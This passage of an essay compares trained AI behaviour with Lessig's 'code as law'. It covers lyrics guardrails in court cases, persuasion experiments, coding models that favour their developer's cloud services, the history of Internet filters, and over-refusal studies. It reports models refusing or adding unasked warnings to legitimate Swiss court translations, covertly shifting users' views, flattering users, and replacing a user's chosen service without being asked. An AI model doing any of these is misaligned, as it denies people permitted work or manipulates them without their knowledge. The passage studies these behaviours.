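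Companies therefore put a filter behind the model. If a filter caught 95 percent of the 20,000 failures in the made-up example, 1,000 would remain. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has such "guardrails" for lyrics, and they have figured in a lawsuit brought by Concord and other music publishers. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that Anthropic told the court any past failure of the guardrails would have been "a 'bug,' not a 'feature'". The two sides then agreed that Anthropic would keep its guardrails and apply them to future models, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). Such a promise is easier to make about a separate filter, which can stay in place from one model to the next, than about weights, which change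 with each new model.

The guardrails later helped the publishers' case. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the guardrails analysed users' prompts and Claude's replies, and so alerted Anthropic when the replies contained lyrics. The court held that this could plausibly show that the company knew of specific infringements.

The parties also dispute who is responsible for a reply that no programmer wrote. Anthropic argued in an April 2026 filing that users cause any lyrics Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). In November 2025, a Munich court had held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for lyrics its models produced, in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright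 lawsuit* reports that the court held the company responsible because simple prompts had been enough to get the lyrics and because it had chosen the training data and trained the models. The court also ruled that lyrics memorised in a model count as a reproduction even before anyone asks for them, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before a higher court.

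The Munich view seems stronger for simple prompts, since a user who types only a song's title has not supplied its words. Anthropic's argument becomes stronger when a user has worked hard to get round repeated refusals. The American judge has not yet decided the question. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing in October 2026 she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

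### Trained models on Grimmelmann's four points

| Consequence of using software | Trained model compared with a written program | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It applies rules without judgment | Better, but less consistent | The model can respond to circumstances that no programmer foresaw, and may respond differently next time |
| It need not be transparent | Worse | The developers cannot read the rule either |
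| People cannot ignore it | Mixed | A user can rephrase or try again, but a user who gives up has met a locked door |
| It can fail suddenly | Worse in one way, better in another | An update changes the model for everyone at once, while individual failures are frequent and mostly small |

A trained model can exercise more judgment than a conventional program. Cooper and colleagues suggest in passing that machine learning code may resemble legal standards more than rules, and a model that lets a reviewer quote two lines behaves rather like someone applying a standard. But a judge can ask for evidence that someone is a reviewer, and must give reasons that a higher court can check. The model usually has only the user's word, and a pirate can claim to be a reviewer just as easily.

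A trained model is less transparent than a written program. Deep Blue's programmers could not explain its moves, but they had written the program that chose them. Developers of a trained model have to study it from outside, by sending it many requests and counting the replies. Larsen found that, for one model, trying each request only once gave a misleading result for about 7.5 percent of requests, and recommended ten attempts where the temperature varies. Anyone who wants to know a model's rule on lyrics can therefore learn only how often it declines requests for them, and has to count again after each update.

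## Do the habits trained into AI models change what their users do?

Lessig's claim was about behaviour: a speed bump slows drivers whether or not they agree with it. If a trained disposition works like code in his sense, it should change what users write, buy or decide. Researchers have run many experiments on this, but the results often mix three effects. Take a student who writes an essay on nuclear power with an AI assistant. Her essay may differ from the one she would have written alone for several reasons:

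- **She used an assistant at all.** To measure this, researchers would compare people who have an even-handed assistant with people who have none.
- **The developer's training favours one side.** This calls for a comparison between different developers' models, or versions of one model, under the same instructions.
- **Somebody told the assistant what to argue.** The student may have asked for the case against nuclear power, or a business may have put that instruction in the system prompt. The test is to run one model with and without the instruction.

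The developer's choice matters most for the comparison with code, and experiments isolate it least often.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. A hidden instruction steered its suggestions in favour of social media in one group and against it in the other.

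People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35 percent of those who had written alone. As a fraction of the usual spread of answers, the effect was 0.5 on the posts and about 0.2 on the survey. The survey came in the same session, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

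The assistant influenced the fastest writers most, perhaps because paid participants accept suggestions to finish sooner, but it also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on the post. Few noticed the slant, and even among people whose view the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

Both assisted groups used the same tool, so the difference between them came from the slant. However, the researchers created that slant with a deliberately strong instruction. They also found that GPT-3 tended to drift towards whatever opinion the writer had already expressed, so they had the software repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

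Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments, on 1,485 and 1,097 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. Users of a slanted assistant moved nearly half a point towards its position on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, the researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect than writing with the assistant. Yet in the first experiment, the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of the suggestions also moved towards the assistant's position. About three-quarters of users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. These experiments also measured only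 short-term effects.

Warning people about the bias made no difference, whether before or afterwards. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots persuade people less when the chatbots disclose that they are meant to persuade. In the fuller version of this disclosure, users saw the chatbot's exact instructions before the chat, and banners stayed above and below the message window throughout. This may explain why disclosure worked there. People may also find it easier to resist an open argument than a suggestion for their own next sentence.

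Where AI text appears can also change how much it influences users. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results with or without an AI summary. Those who read a summary reported opinions, intentions and policy views closer to its position. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle increased its effect on opinions, but not on intentions or policy views. The model writes the summary, but a programmer decides where it goes, much as a programmer at AOL decided the size of a chat room.

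### Models told to persuade

In the largest experiments, researchers instruct models to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved about 9 points on average towards the position the model had argued.

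That average mostly reflects the instruction, since the researchers told every model to persuade. But they gave different models the same instructions, so differences between the models are evidence about training. The clearest comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o that are about the same size but that OpenAI trained differently after pretraining. The March 2025 version moved people 11.8 points and the August 2024 version moved them 8.6. When the researchers compared the two directly, they estimated the gap at 3.5 points. The share of claims that the fact-checking rated accurate was also about 12.5 points lower for the newer version.

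The wording of the instruction made a difference of similar size. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. So a developer's change to training can matter as much as the wording of a request, though the experiment does not show whether OpenAI meant to make GPT-4o more persuasive.

### Models left to themselves

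Most people who use a chatbot don't ask it to persuade them. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied 935 registered US voters when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected presidential candidates. Of these, 695 discussed the two men's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The researchers did not tell the models to favour either candidate, but Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points.

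The models leaned towards Biden, and training after pretraining seems to have strengthened that lean. In simulated elections, the pretrained version of the open model Mixtral chose Trump 53 times out of 100, while the version trained to follow instructions chose Biden every time. Potter and colleagues could not tell which feature of the conversations changed people's minds.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, reached a different result by directly comparing steered and unsteered models in conversations with voters about a policy issue. Models instructed to argue one side moved opinions by more than 10 points compared with the same models without that instruction. The unsteered models had no detectable effect, and the results ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

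The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Potter and colleagues asked about two famous politicians, used older models and measured support for a candidate, while Aldahoul and colleagues asked about policies. The later experiment seems the better guide to a developer's default, because it separates the default from the instruction. It does not rule out a smaller effect, or one that builds up over months of use. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which. This isolates the effect of a slant, but the researchers had created the slant themselves.

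### From opinions to actions

Lessig was interested in what people do, and their opinions may be a poor guide to that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 British adults to support a real petition, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

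The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Facts changed opinions, but telling a model to rely on facts about the issue produced the fewest extra signatures of eight strategies. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An experiment that measures only opinions may therefore miss how well a model can get people to act on views they already hold.

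*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against human persuaders on 6,923 people. Models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited a model to human reply lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. They also contacted participants again months later, which few experiments on chatbot persuasion have done. The table includes the one-month follow-up from the 2025 experiments.

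| What researchers measured | Right after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Political opinions after talking to GPT-4o (2025 experiments) | The full effect | 36 to 42 percent of the effect after one month |
| Political opinions after talking to an AI (2026 experiments) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Political opinions after talking to a human persuader (2026) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be chance |
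| Donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus, after talking to an AI (2026) | 21 pence more than without persuasion | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |

So a single conversation has a large effect that mostly fades. People who use a chatbot every day may keep renewing the effect or learn to discount it, and these experiments cannot show which. The participants were also paid for their attention. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that records of ordinary chats are more realistic but weren't designed to show cause and effect.

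### After a refusal

Developers also influence users by deciding what their models will refuse to do. Hackenburg and Wagner's team noted that if rival campaigns all rely on the same models, a developer could favour one side by choosing which positions the models will argue for. How much power that gives a developer depends on whether people who are refused give up, rephrase the request, switch to another model or look elsewhere.

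There is little evidence on this. Most user studies have asked which refusals people prefer, and people generally prefer those that give a reason and offer an alternative, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that flat refusals drew the worst reactions and partial help the least bad. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with people who had used chatbots for mental health support. One had been discussing how the effects of alcohol change with age when the chatbot declined to give medical advice. Several users felt insulted or watched, and wanted a chance to explain what they had meant.

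These findings concern feelings and ratings. An experiment on behaviour would randomly give some users a refusal and others an answer to the same harmless question, then track what both groups did for the rest of the day. Larsen's finding that a second attempt often succeeds with small models covers only people who try again, but Lessig's claim depends on how many don't. That number probably depends on whether the user is curious or determined, and whether a search engine could satisfy the request.

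### Which supplier the coding assistant picks

Programmers now let AI models write much of their code, and the models have to choose which other companies' products the code uses. For example, a program that stores files online needs a storage service from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or another supplier, and the model picks one if the programmer doesn't name one.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether models pick their own developer's services. They wrote 20 tasks that several suppliers' services could perform equally well, and gave them to ten models with ties to a supplier and three without. In one task, passing messages between programs, Amazon's models used Amazon's service and all the others, including the unaffiliated ones, used Google's. Popularity clearly plays a part, so they counted only how much more often a model chose its developer's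 services than the unaffiliated models did.

Six of the ten models with ties to a supplier clearly favoured that supplier when they wrote a single piece of code. The largest preference was 18.8 percentage points, shown by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the same model worked as an agent writing a ten-file project, it favoured Google by 39.2 points, and all seven affiliated models tested as agents favoured their own supplier. Early choices also persisted. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google's services made up about 90 percent of the supplier choices in four later files with unrelated tasks. Showing models a list of the alternatives did not reliably remove the preference.

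This is the best evidence in this area on how developers' models behave without a researcher's instruction, because nobody told the models which supplier to favour. It does not show that Google or Amazon trained their models to do this, since a developer's own documentation might be more common in its training data. The experiment had no human participants, so it measured the models' code but not how often programmers notice the choice of supplier and change it.

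Other work finds habits unrelated to who owns the model. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models strongly favour Python and widely used libraries (ready-made code that programmers reuse). This often gives working code, but users, especially beginners, may trust the choice too much. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) measured how unevenly models spread their choices of supplier, and found a median of 0.80 on a scale from 0 (all suppliers get an equal share) to 1 (one supplier gets everything). As Catal and colleagues note, the same research found models replacing a service the user had already chosen for their code, without being asked.

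### Steering that adjusts to the driver

The legal scholar Karen Yeung described a similar kind of influence before chatbots became common. Her work built on the "nudge", a term popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein for a design that predictably changes people's choices without forbidding any option or greatly changing their incentives. For example, a cafeteria can nudge its customers by putting the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. In *'Hypernudge'*, Yeung (2017) argued that companies with large amounts of personal data can nudge people far more powerfully.

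Yeung compared a speed bump with Google Maps. A speed bump is the same for everyone, so it slows ambulances as well as reckless drivers. Google Maps suggests a route and, if drivers turn off it, suggests another based on live data about their position and the traffic. They are always free to ignore it. Yeung called such a system a hypernudge because it keeps adjusting to the person's behaviour, sends data back to the company and takes account of trends among all its users. It can also affect far more people, since a speed bump affects one or two cars at a time, while one change by Facebook can affect millions of people.

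AI models match some of this description. A chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just written, and an update reaches everyone who uses the model. When OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train the GPT-4o update that flattered people, it created a feedback loop across all its users, although this loop took far longer than a change of route.

Personalisation, which is central to Yeung's idea, has so far added little to AI models' persuasiveness. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and Tappin's team gave models information about the person they were trying to persuade, such as her initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions her age and politics. This increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1. But these were single conversations with strangers, and a chatbot with months of someone's chats might do better.

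Yeung also assumed a designer who steers people in a direction the designer prefers. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model may favour an opinion by accident. In *Shaping Minds with Machines*, Kuenzler and Schmid likewise trace models' slants to the whole process of producing text, including design choices that developers may or may not have intended.

### A wall, a default or a norm?

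Of a model's trained habits, refusal is the most like a wall, because the user does not get what she asked for, though she may get it by rephrasing. An agent without access to a bank account cannot use the account at all, but programmers set that limit in ordinary code, not through training.

The choice of supplier in generated code looks like a default, the option that takes effect unless someone changes it. A programmer can change it with one sentence if she knows there was a choice. Autocomplete is also partly a default, because accepting the suggested words takes one key and thinking of others takes effort. But people can normally avoid a default's effect by rejecting it, and in the 2026 writing experiments, people who rejected every suggestion still changed their views.

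That is more like Lessig's point about norms, which people can absorb until they follow them without anyone watching. *Let Them Down Easy!* offers some support, as it found that a model's response to a request explained about 22 percent of the variation in participants' ethical judgments, while the user's intention explained almost none. People may therefore learn what a model ought to refuse partly from what it does refuse. The comparison with norms is imperfect, because norms usually work through a wish for other people's approval, and Jakesch and colleagues saw little sign that writers felt obliged to please the assistant. They thought it at least as likely that people infer their opinions from what they write.

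Present evidence suggests that models mostly influence users by setting defaults, which are stronger when they are harder to change. A student can delete a suggested sentence in a second, but a company whose agent has built ten files around one supplier's services may have to rewrite most of them to switch suppliers.

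## What did the fights over Internet filters show, and do AI refusals repeat them?

AI refusals resemble the barriers to online speech that Americans began fighting over in the mid-1990s. Civil liberties groups defeated a federal law partly by pointing to private filtering software, which Lessig thought could do more damage than the law.

### The Communications Decency Act

Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in 1996 to keep sexual material away from children online. The act made it a crime to send an indecent message to someone the sender knew was under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could find it. Speakers had a defence if they took effective steps to keep children out, such as asking for a credit card. The ban reached well beyond pornography. Leggiere notes in *Constitutionalist in Cyberspace*, a profile of Lessig, that an adult who emailed Chaucer's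 works to a high-school senior would have committed a crime.

In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Supreme Court struck most of this down. The vote was unanimous on the display ban and 7 to 2 on the ban on sending, according to *Ashcroft v. ACLU II*. The majority found the act's key terms vague and far too broad. *What Things Regulate Speech* (Lessig, 1998) gives another reason. American courts let a law burden adults to protect children if no gentler method would work, and the act's opponents persuaded the justices that gentler methods existed. Their lawyer told the Court that parents could already get programs that screened the web.

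In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately and called the Communications Decency Act an attempt to create "adult zones" on the Internet. States had long kept minors out of bars and strip clubs, and she thought such a law was valid if adults could still get the material and minors had no right to it. A club can keep minors out because staff can see who comes through the door. On the Internet of 1997, nobody could tell who was a child. If a minor joined a chat room, the act would have required every adult there to stop talking about sex, as if a bookseller had to stop selling pornographic magazines to anyone once a child walked in.

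O'Connor did not expect this to last. Citing Lessig, she wrote that people could build barriers online and use them to check identity, and that some websites had begun to do so. She would have upheld the act only for messages that a sender knew would reach nobody but minors.

### A standard for labels

The filtering programs of 1997 mostly worked from keywords and lists of forbidden addresses. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, had a more ambitious project, the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS). Resnick and Miller (1996) presented it in *PICS* as a way to control access "without censorship".

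PICS was a shared format for labels. Paul Resnick, one of its developers, explained in *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ* (1999) that it separated six jobs that one company had usually done: choosing the categories, assigning labels, distributing them, writing the filter, deciding what to block, and running the filter. An author could rate her own pages for language, nudity, sex and violence under one organisation's scheme. A church group could then suggest which ratings to block, and a parent could install the group's settings with one click in a Microsoft browser.

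Lessig attacked PICS in *Tyranny in the Infrastructure* (1997), a *Wired* essay whose subtitle suggested that the standard might be worse than the act. He accepted that parents could filter their own computers, but objected that the same labels would work anywhere between the author and the reader. An employer, an Internet provider or a government could therefore filter too, which he called filtering "upstream". If a search engine dropped pages with a certain label from its results, the user would see a normal list and have no way of knowing that pages were missing. According to the law professor Jonathan Weinberg, whom Lessig cites, the designers considered making such filters notify users but decided against it.

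This was why an open law worried Lessig less. People can read a statute, vote against its sponsors and challenge it in court, where opponents of the Communications Decency Act had just won. Someone who does not know a page is missing cannot do any of this. American constitutional limits on censorship also bind the government but generally leave a private search engine free to drop any page it likes.

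Resnick fairly answered part of this by pointing out that a government could build a national firewall without PICS. He also expected the standard to shift some control from governments to individuals. But he accepted that making control easier would increase it overall, since "when the price of something drops, more of it will be consumed", and that without PICS a government would have found it hard to compel filtering based on other people's labels. Lessig worried most about governments that would need such labels because they would not pay to rate the whole web themselves. He reported that Taiwan was already exploring such a scheme.

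Another law professor, Michael Froomkin, objected that Lessig had not shown that PICS would catch on. Lessig answered that he was working out the consequences of a design, not predicting its success. Froomkin's doubt proved sound, as few authors labelled their pages and the consortium replaced PICS with another standard in 2009. Search engines and Internet providers took up filtering anyway, using their own ratings.

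### Proving age or labelling speech

Although Lessig had called PICS "the devil" and Resnick had helped to invent it, the two wrote a paper together, *Zoning Speech on the Internet* (Lessig and Resnick, 1999), which mentions both facts. The paper starts from the fact that a sender knows what she has published but not who is reading it, while a reader knows her own age and country but has to open a page to learn what it contains. The Internet provider between them knows neither the content nor the reader's age and country. A law that forbids some speech to some readers therefore has to make somebody find out the missing information.

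The law must also say what senders should do when they do not know whether someone is allowed to see their material. If they must block everyone who has not shown that they are allowed, they will turn away many adults. If they may admit everyone not known to be barred, they have no reason to ask, and children get through. Better information improves either rule, and it can come from tagging people, which is zoning, or from tagging speech, which allows filtering.

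| Method | Who does the work | What else it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Adults prove their age (zoning) | Every adult who wants the material, and the sites that check | Other rules that depend on who or where someone is, such as taxes and gambling bans |
| A child's browser announces a child (zoning) | Parents who want the block, and sites with adult material | Sites learn which visitors are children |
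| Authors or raters label pages (filtering) | Authors, or companies that pay people to rate | Anyone between author and reader can block any subject that has a label |
| Internet providers block | Providers, who start with the least information | Private control over everything that customers do online, and obstacles to new kinds of software |

Lessig and Resnick favoured the second method. A "kids-mode" browser would tell each site that its user was a minor, and the law would require the site to hold back material harmful to minors. Nobody would have to verify the signal, because it only restricts access and so gives people no reason to fake it. If 50 of a site's 1,000 visitors are children, requiring adults to prove their age burdens 950 people, while the kids-mode rule burdens the parents of the 50 children, who tick a box and keep a password secret. They conceded that neither kind of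 American law would do much about foreign websites.

The table's last column mattered most to them because they expected a method's side effects to outlast the worry about pornography that had prompted it. Even small design changes alter these effects. If sites label their pages and the child's browser does the blocking, the child misses the same pages as before, but every reader can now see which pages are labelled, and the sites do not learn who is a child.

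Congress had already chosen the first method. Its second attempt, the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, covered only material harmful to minors on commercial websites, but it still relied on adults to prove their age. Lessig and Resnick proposed the kids-mode browser as a less restrictive alternative. The courts never let the act take effect. In 2004 the Supreme Court kept it on hold by 5 votes to 4, reasoning that filters on home computers would probably burden speech less and work better than the act. The Court therefore favoured a different alternative from the one Lessig had proposed.

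### Secret lists in public libraries

Lessig objected that the filters of the time were crude and that nobody could inspect them. Companies sold encrypted lists of banned sites and treated the contents as trade secrets. CyberSitter reportedly threatened legal action against the founder of an anti-censorship group, claiming that he had obtained its list illegally. It also deleted forbidden words from pages, so that "President Clinton opposes homosexual marriage" would have become "President Clinton opposes marriage". Other filters blocked pages about AIDS, vegetarian pages with links to animal rights, and sites that criticised filters.

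These were anecdotes, as Lessig said, and a list that nobody can read is hard to test. Better evidence came from a lawsuit that the American Library Association brought after Congress made filters a condition of certain federal funds for libraries in 2000. Chief Judge Edward Becker's opinion in *American Library Association v. United States* (2002) records that even the government's expert found that between 6 and 15 percent of the blocked pages he examined from public libraries did not fit the filter companies' own definitions of sexual content. One wrongly blocked site belonged to an orphanage in Honduras.

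Becker and two other judges struck the condition down. They worried that adults who had to ask a librarian to unblock a site might be too embarrassed to ask, or might lose their anonymity, as HeraldNet's *Judge strikes down porn filter law for libraries* reports. Lessig had expected such challenges to succeed because he thought the libraries' tradition of open access would outweigh their equally old habit of choosing what to stock.

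The Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003) reasoned that libraries had always chosen what to stock. They had never had to stock pornography on paper, so they did not have to supply it on a screen. Wrong blocks mattered less, in his view, because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a page or switch the filter off. Two justices whose votes he needed also relied on this. The government's lawyer had assured the Court that nobody would have to explain why they were asking. The majority therefore accepted filters known to be inaccurate, on the understanding that librarians could override them.

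### Zoning comes back

O'Connor's forecast came true, but later than her opinion suggests. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to verify their visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors may have to show government identification.

Texas chose the method that Lessig and Resnick had thought more burdensome. Their legal argument relied on the rule that a law restricting adults had to be the least burdensome one that would work. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that the Texas law restricts adults only incidentally and so need not pass that test. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have required Texas to show that no method less burdensome to adults would work as well. A legislature can now require adults to identify themselves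 even if a kids-mode signal would protect children equally well.

The kids-mode idea has some support elsewhere. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, requires the makers of operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age bracket on to apps. Lessig and Resnick guessed in 1999 that the signal would end up in the operating system.

AI companies have introduced zoning of their own. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate the ages of ChatGPT's users from, among other things, the times of day they are active, how they use the product and how old the account is. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the settings for teenagers, which restrict sexual role play and graphic violence, among other things.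 An adult can remove these restrictions by sending a selfie to a company that verifies ages.

Estimating age from behaviour distributes the burden in a way that the 1999 paper did not cover. Most adults do nothing, although the company has to study their behaviour to make this possible. Adults whose habits resemble a teenager's have to prove their age. If the estimate were wrong for 2 percent of 100 million adults, two million people would have to send in a picture of themselves or accept a more restricted product.

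Age estimation also combines zoning with filtering, because the estimated age determines which refusals apply. Two people can ask the same question and get different answers without either knowing that the company has sorted them. Lessig and Resnick warned that a system that separates children from adults can separate other groups too. The same kind of system could apply different refusals by country or occupation if a company or government wanted that.

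### How often models refuse harmless requests

A model that refuses a harmless request makes the same kind of mistake as a filter that blocks an orphanage. Researchers call this over-refusal. An early test, XSTest, has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). According to *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026), current models largely pass it. This is an advance on CyberSitter, which could not tell a harmless use of a word from a harmful one.

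AI models still make mistakes when the material itself is disturbing. Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use models on the court's own machines to draft translations and summaries. The models sometimes refuse to handle criminal rulings, which describe rape and child abuse in detail. Wuhrmann and colleagues searched more than 15,000 public rulings, kept 100 of the most severe passages and turned them into 5,200 requests in German, French, Italian and English. They put each request three times to five open-weight models. Three other models judged which replies were refusals, and agreed almost perfectly.

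| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to a summary | Added a warning to a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus (70B) | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

All of these requests were legitimate, so every refusal was an error. Gemma almost never refused, but it attached a warning to about a quarter of its translations, and a count of refusals would miss these warnings. A court cannot use a translated ruling that opens by calling the facts horrific, and the researchers point out that staff may take such remarks as an attempt to influence how they see the case.

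Refusals and warnings depended on the language as much as on the model. Llama refused 1.9 percent of translations into German and 13.6 percent of translations of the same passages into French. GPT-OSS refused most often when translating into Italian (9.0 percent) and least often when translating into English (4.4 percent). Gemma added warnings to 41.2 percent of its English translations, about twice its rate in the other languages. Wuhrmann and colleagues think that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. The two models that often refused were also more likely to do so when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the language of the translation. A French-speaking clerk and a German-speaking clerk at the same court can therefore face different rules when translating the same ruling, even if nobody at the court or the developer intended it.

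The Swiss figures are the share of harmless requests that the models refused, whereas the 6 to 15 percent from the library case was the share of blocked pages that were harmless. Suppose library users ask for 100,000 harmless pages and the filter blocks 1,000 pages, of which 100 are harmless. Ten percent of the blocks are mistakes, but only one harmless request in a thousand fails. The Swiss models refused a far larger share of harmless requests than this imaginary filter blocked, but the researchers had picked the test passages for their severity. Rates in everyday use are probably much lower, but they are harder to measure because someone has to decide which of millions of ordinary requests were harmless.

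Results also differ by field. In Larsen's tests of small models, for instance, replies to copyright requests were far less consistent than replies about self-harm. Tests of five models on one kind of legal text cannot represent medicine or journalism, or the largest commercial systems.

### Who draws the line

In Resnick's scheme, different people could do each of the six jobs, but a chatbot's developer does nearly all of them. It chooses the categories of forbidden request, trains the model to recognise them, decides what to refuse and runs the finished system. A parent who disliked one company's labels could, in principle, have kept the browser and switched to different labels, whereas a ChatGPT user cannot keep the model and replace its refusals with somebody else's.

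She can go to another company. In *Silenced by Design* (2026), El Touny describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a published article and a report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did so. We can't tell from one user's experience how often this happens, but in this case competition gave a reader a way round one company's restrictions. In *Perfect Freedom or Perfect Control?*, a review of Lessig's book, Fried (2000) agreed that zoning was better than filtering but objected that Lessig leaned too far towards political decisions over the separate choices of a market. The Gaza example fits Fried's argument. People whose employer has licensed a single chatbot have less choice, much like library users who had no computer at home.

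A business that builds on a model has more control over what the model refuses than an ordinary user does. Wuhrmann and colleagues tested Llama on a set of requests chosen so that half had caused trouble before. When they added a one-sentence system prompt identifying the court, the refusal rate halved. A longer prompt that expressly permitted sensitive content reduced warnings but had only a moderate effect on refusals. A filter is easier to adjust, because a librarian who unblocks a site knows that it will open.

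### What the user sees

The makers of 1990s filters hid their lists of blocked sites. Some AI developers publish their rules, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which is a clear improvement. But once somebody had decrypted a filter's list, readers could see exactly which sites it blocked. A model has no such list, and its behaviour can depart from the published rules, as Llama's treatment of French presumably does.

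A refusal is at least visible, unlike a page missing from search results, but it may explain little. Copilot cited "blocked content" without identifying who had blocked it or why, and gave more detail only when El Touny pressed for it.

A reply that looks complete but leaves something out is a closer match to upstream filtering. A model might translate a description of an assault in milder words than the original. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to measure this but gave up because their three AI judges could not score it consistently. Clerks at the Swiss court can catch the change because they read the official languages. Most people who ask for a translation can't read the original and would have no reason to suspect a change.

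### Asking again

The Supreme Court upheld library filters because an adult could have them switched off without giving a reason. A chatbot user usually has nobody she can ask to lift a refusal. She can press a feedback button, but to get an answer right away she has to argue with the model, with only her reasons to rely on. The mental health users who wanted a chance to explain themselves after a refusal were asking to do something that the library rules did not require of adults.

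She can also repeat the request. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent every prompt three times and found that chance accounted for 27 percent of the variation in whether a model refused or added a warning. A clerk whose translation fails may therefore succeed by sending the same words again. That makes a wrong refusal easier to get past than a wrong entry on a filter's list, which blocks the page every time until somebody removes it. But a librarian who unblocked a site could also report the error to the company that made the filter. Repeating a request doesn't correct the error, so the next clerk faces the same odds.

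## Can technology enforce rules perfectly, and what follows when safeguards fail?

Some people could always get round an Internet filter, and an AI user who is refused an answer can sometimes get one by asking again. The American law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2008) argued in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* that free societies depend on gaps in enforcement, and that a new kind of device could close them.

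### Recorders that a judge could switch off

Zittrain called the personal computer and the Internet "generative" because anyone could write a program and anyone else could run it without the manufacturer's permission. This openness helped produce the web browser but also let in viruses. He expected frustrated users to turn to products that only the maker could alter, such as the iPhone, games consoles and the TiVo video recorder. He called these "tethered appliances" because the maker stays connected to them and can change them long after the sale. TiVo, for example, could add or remove a feature overnight.

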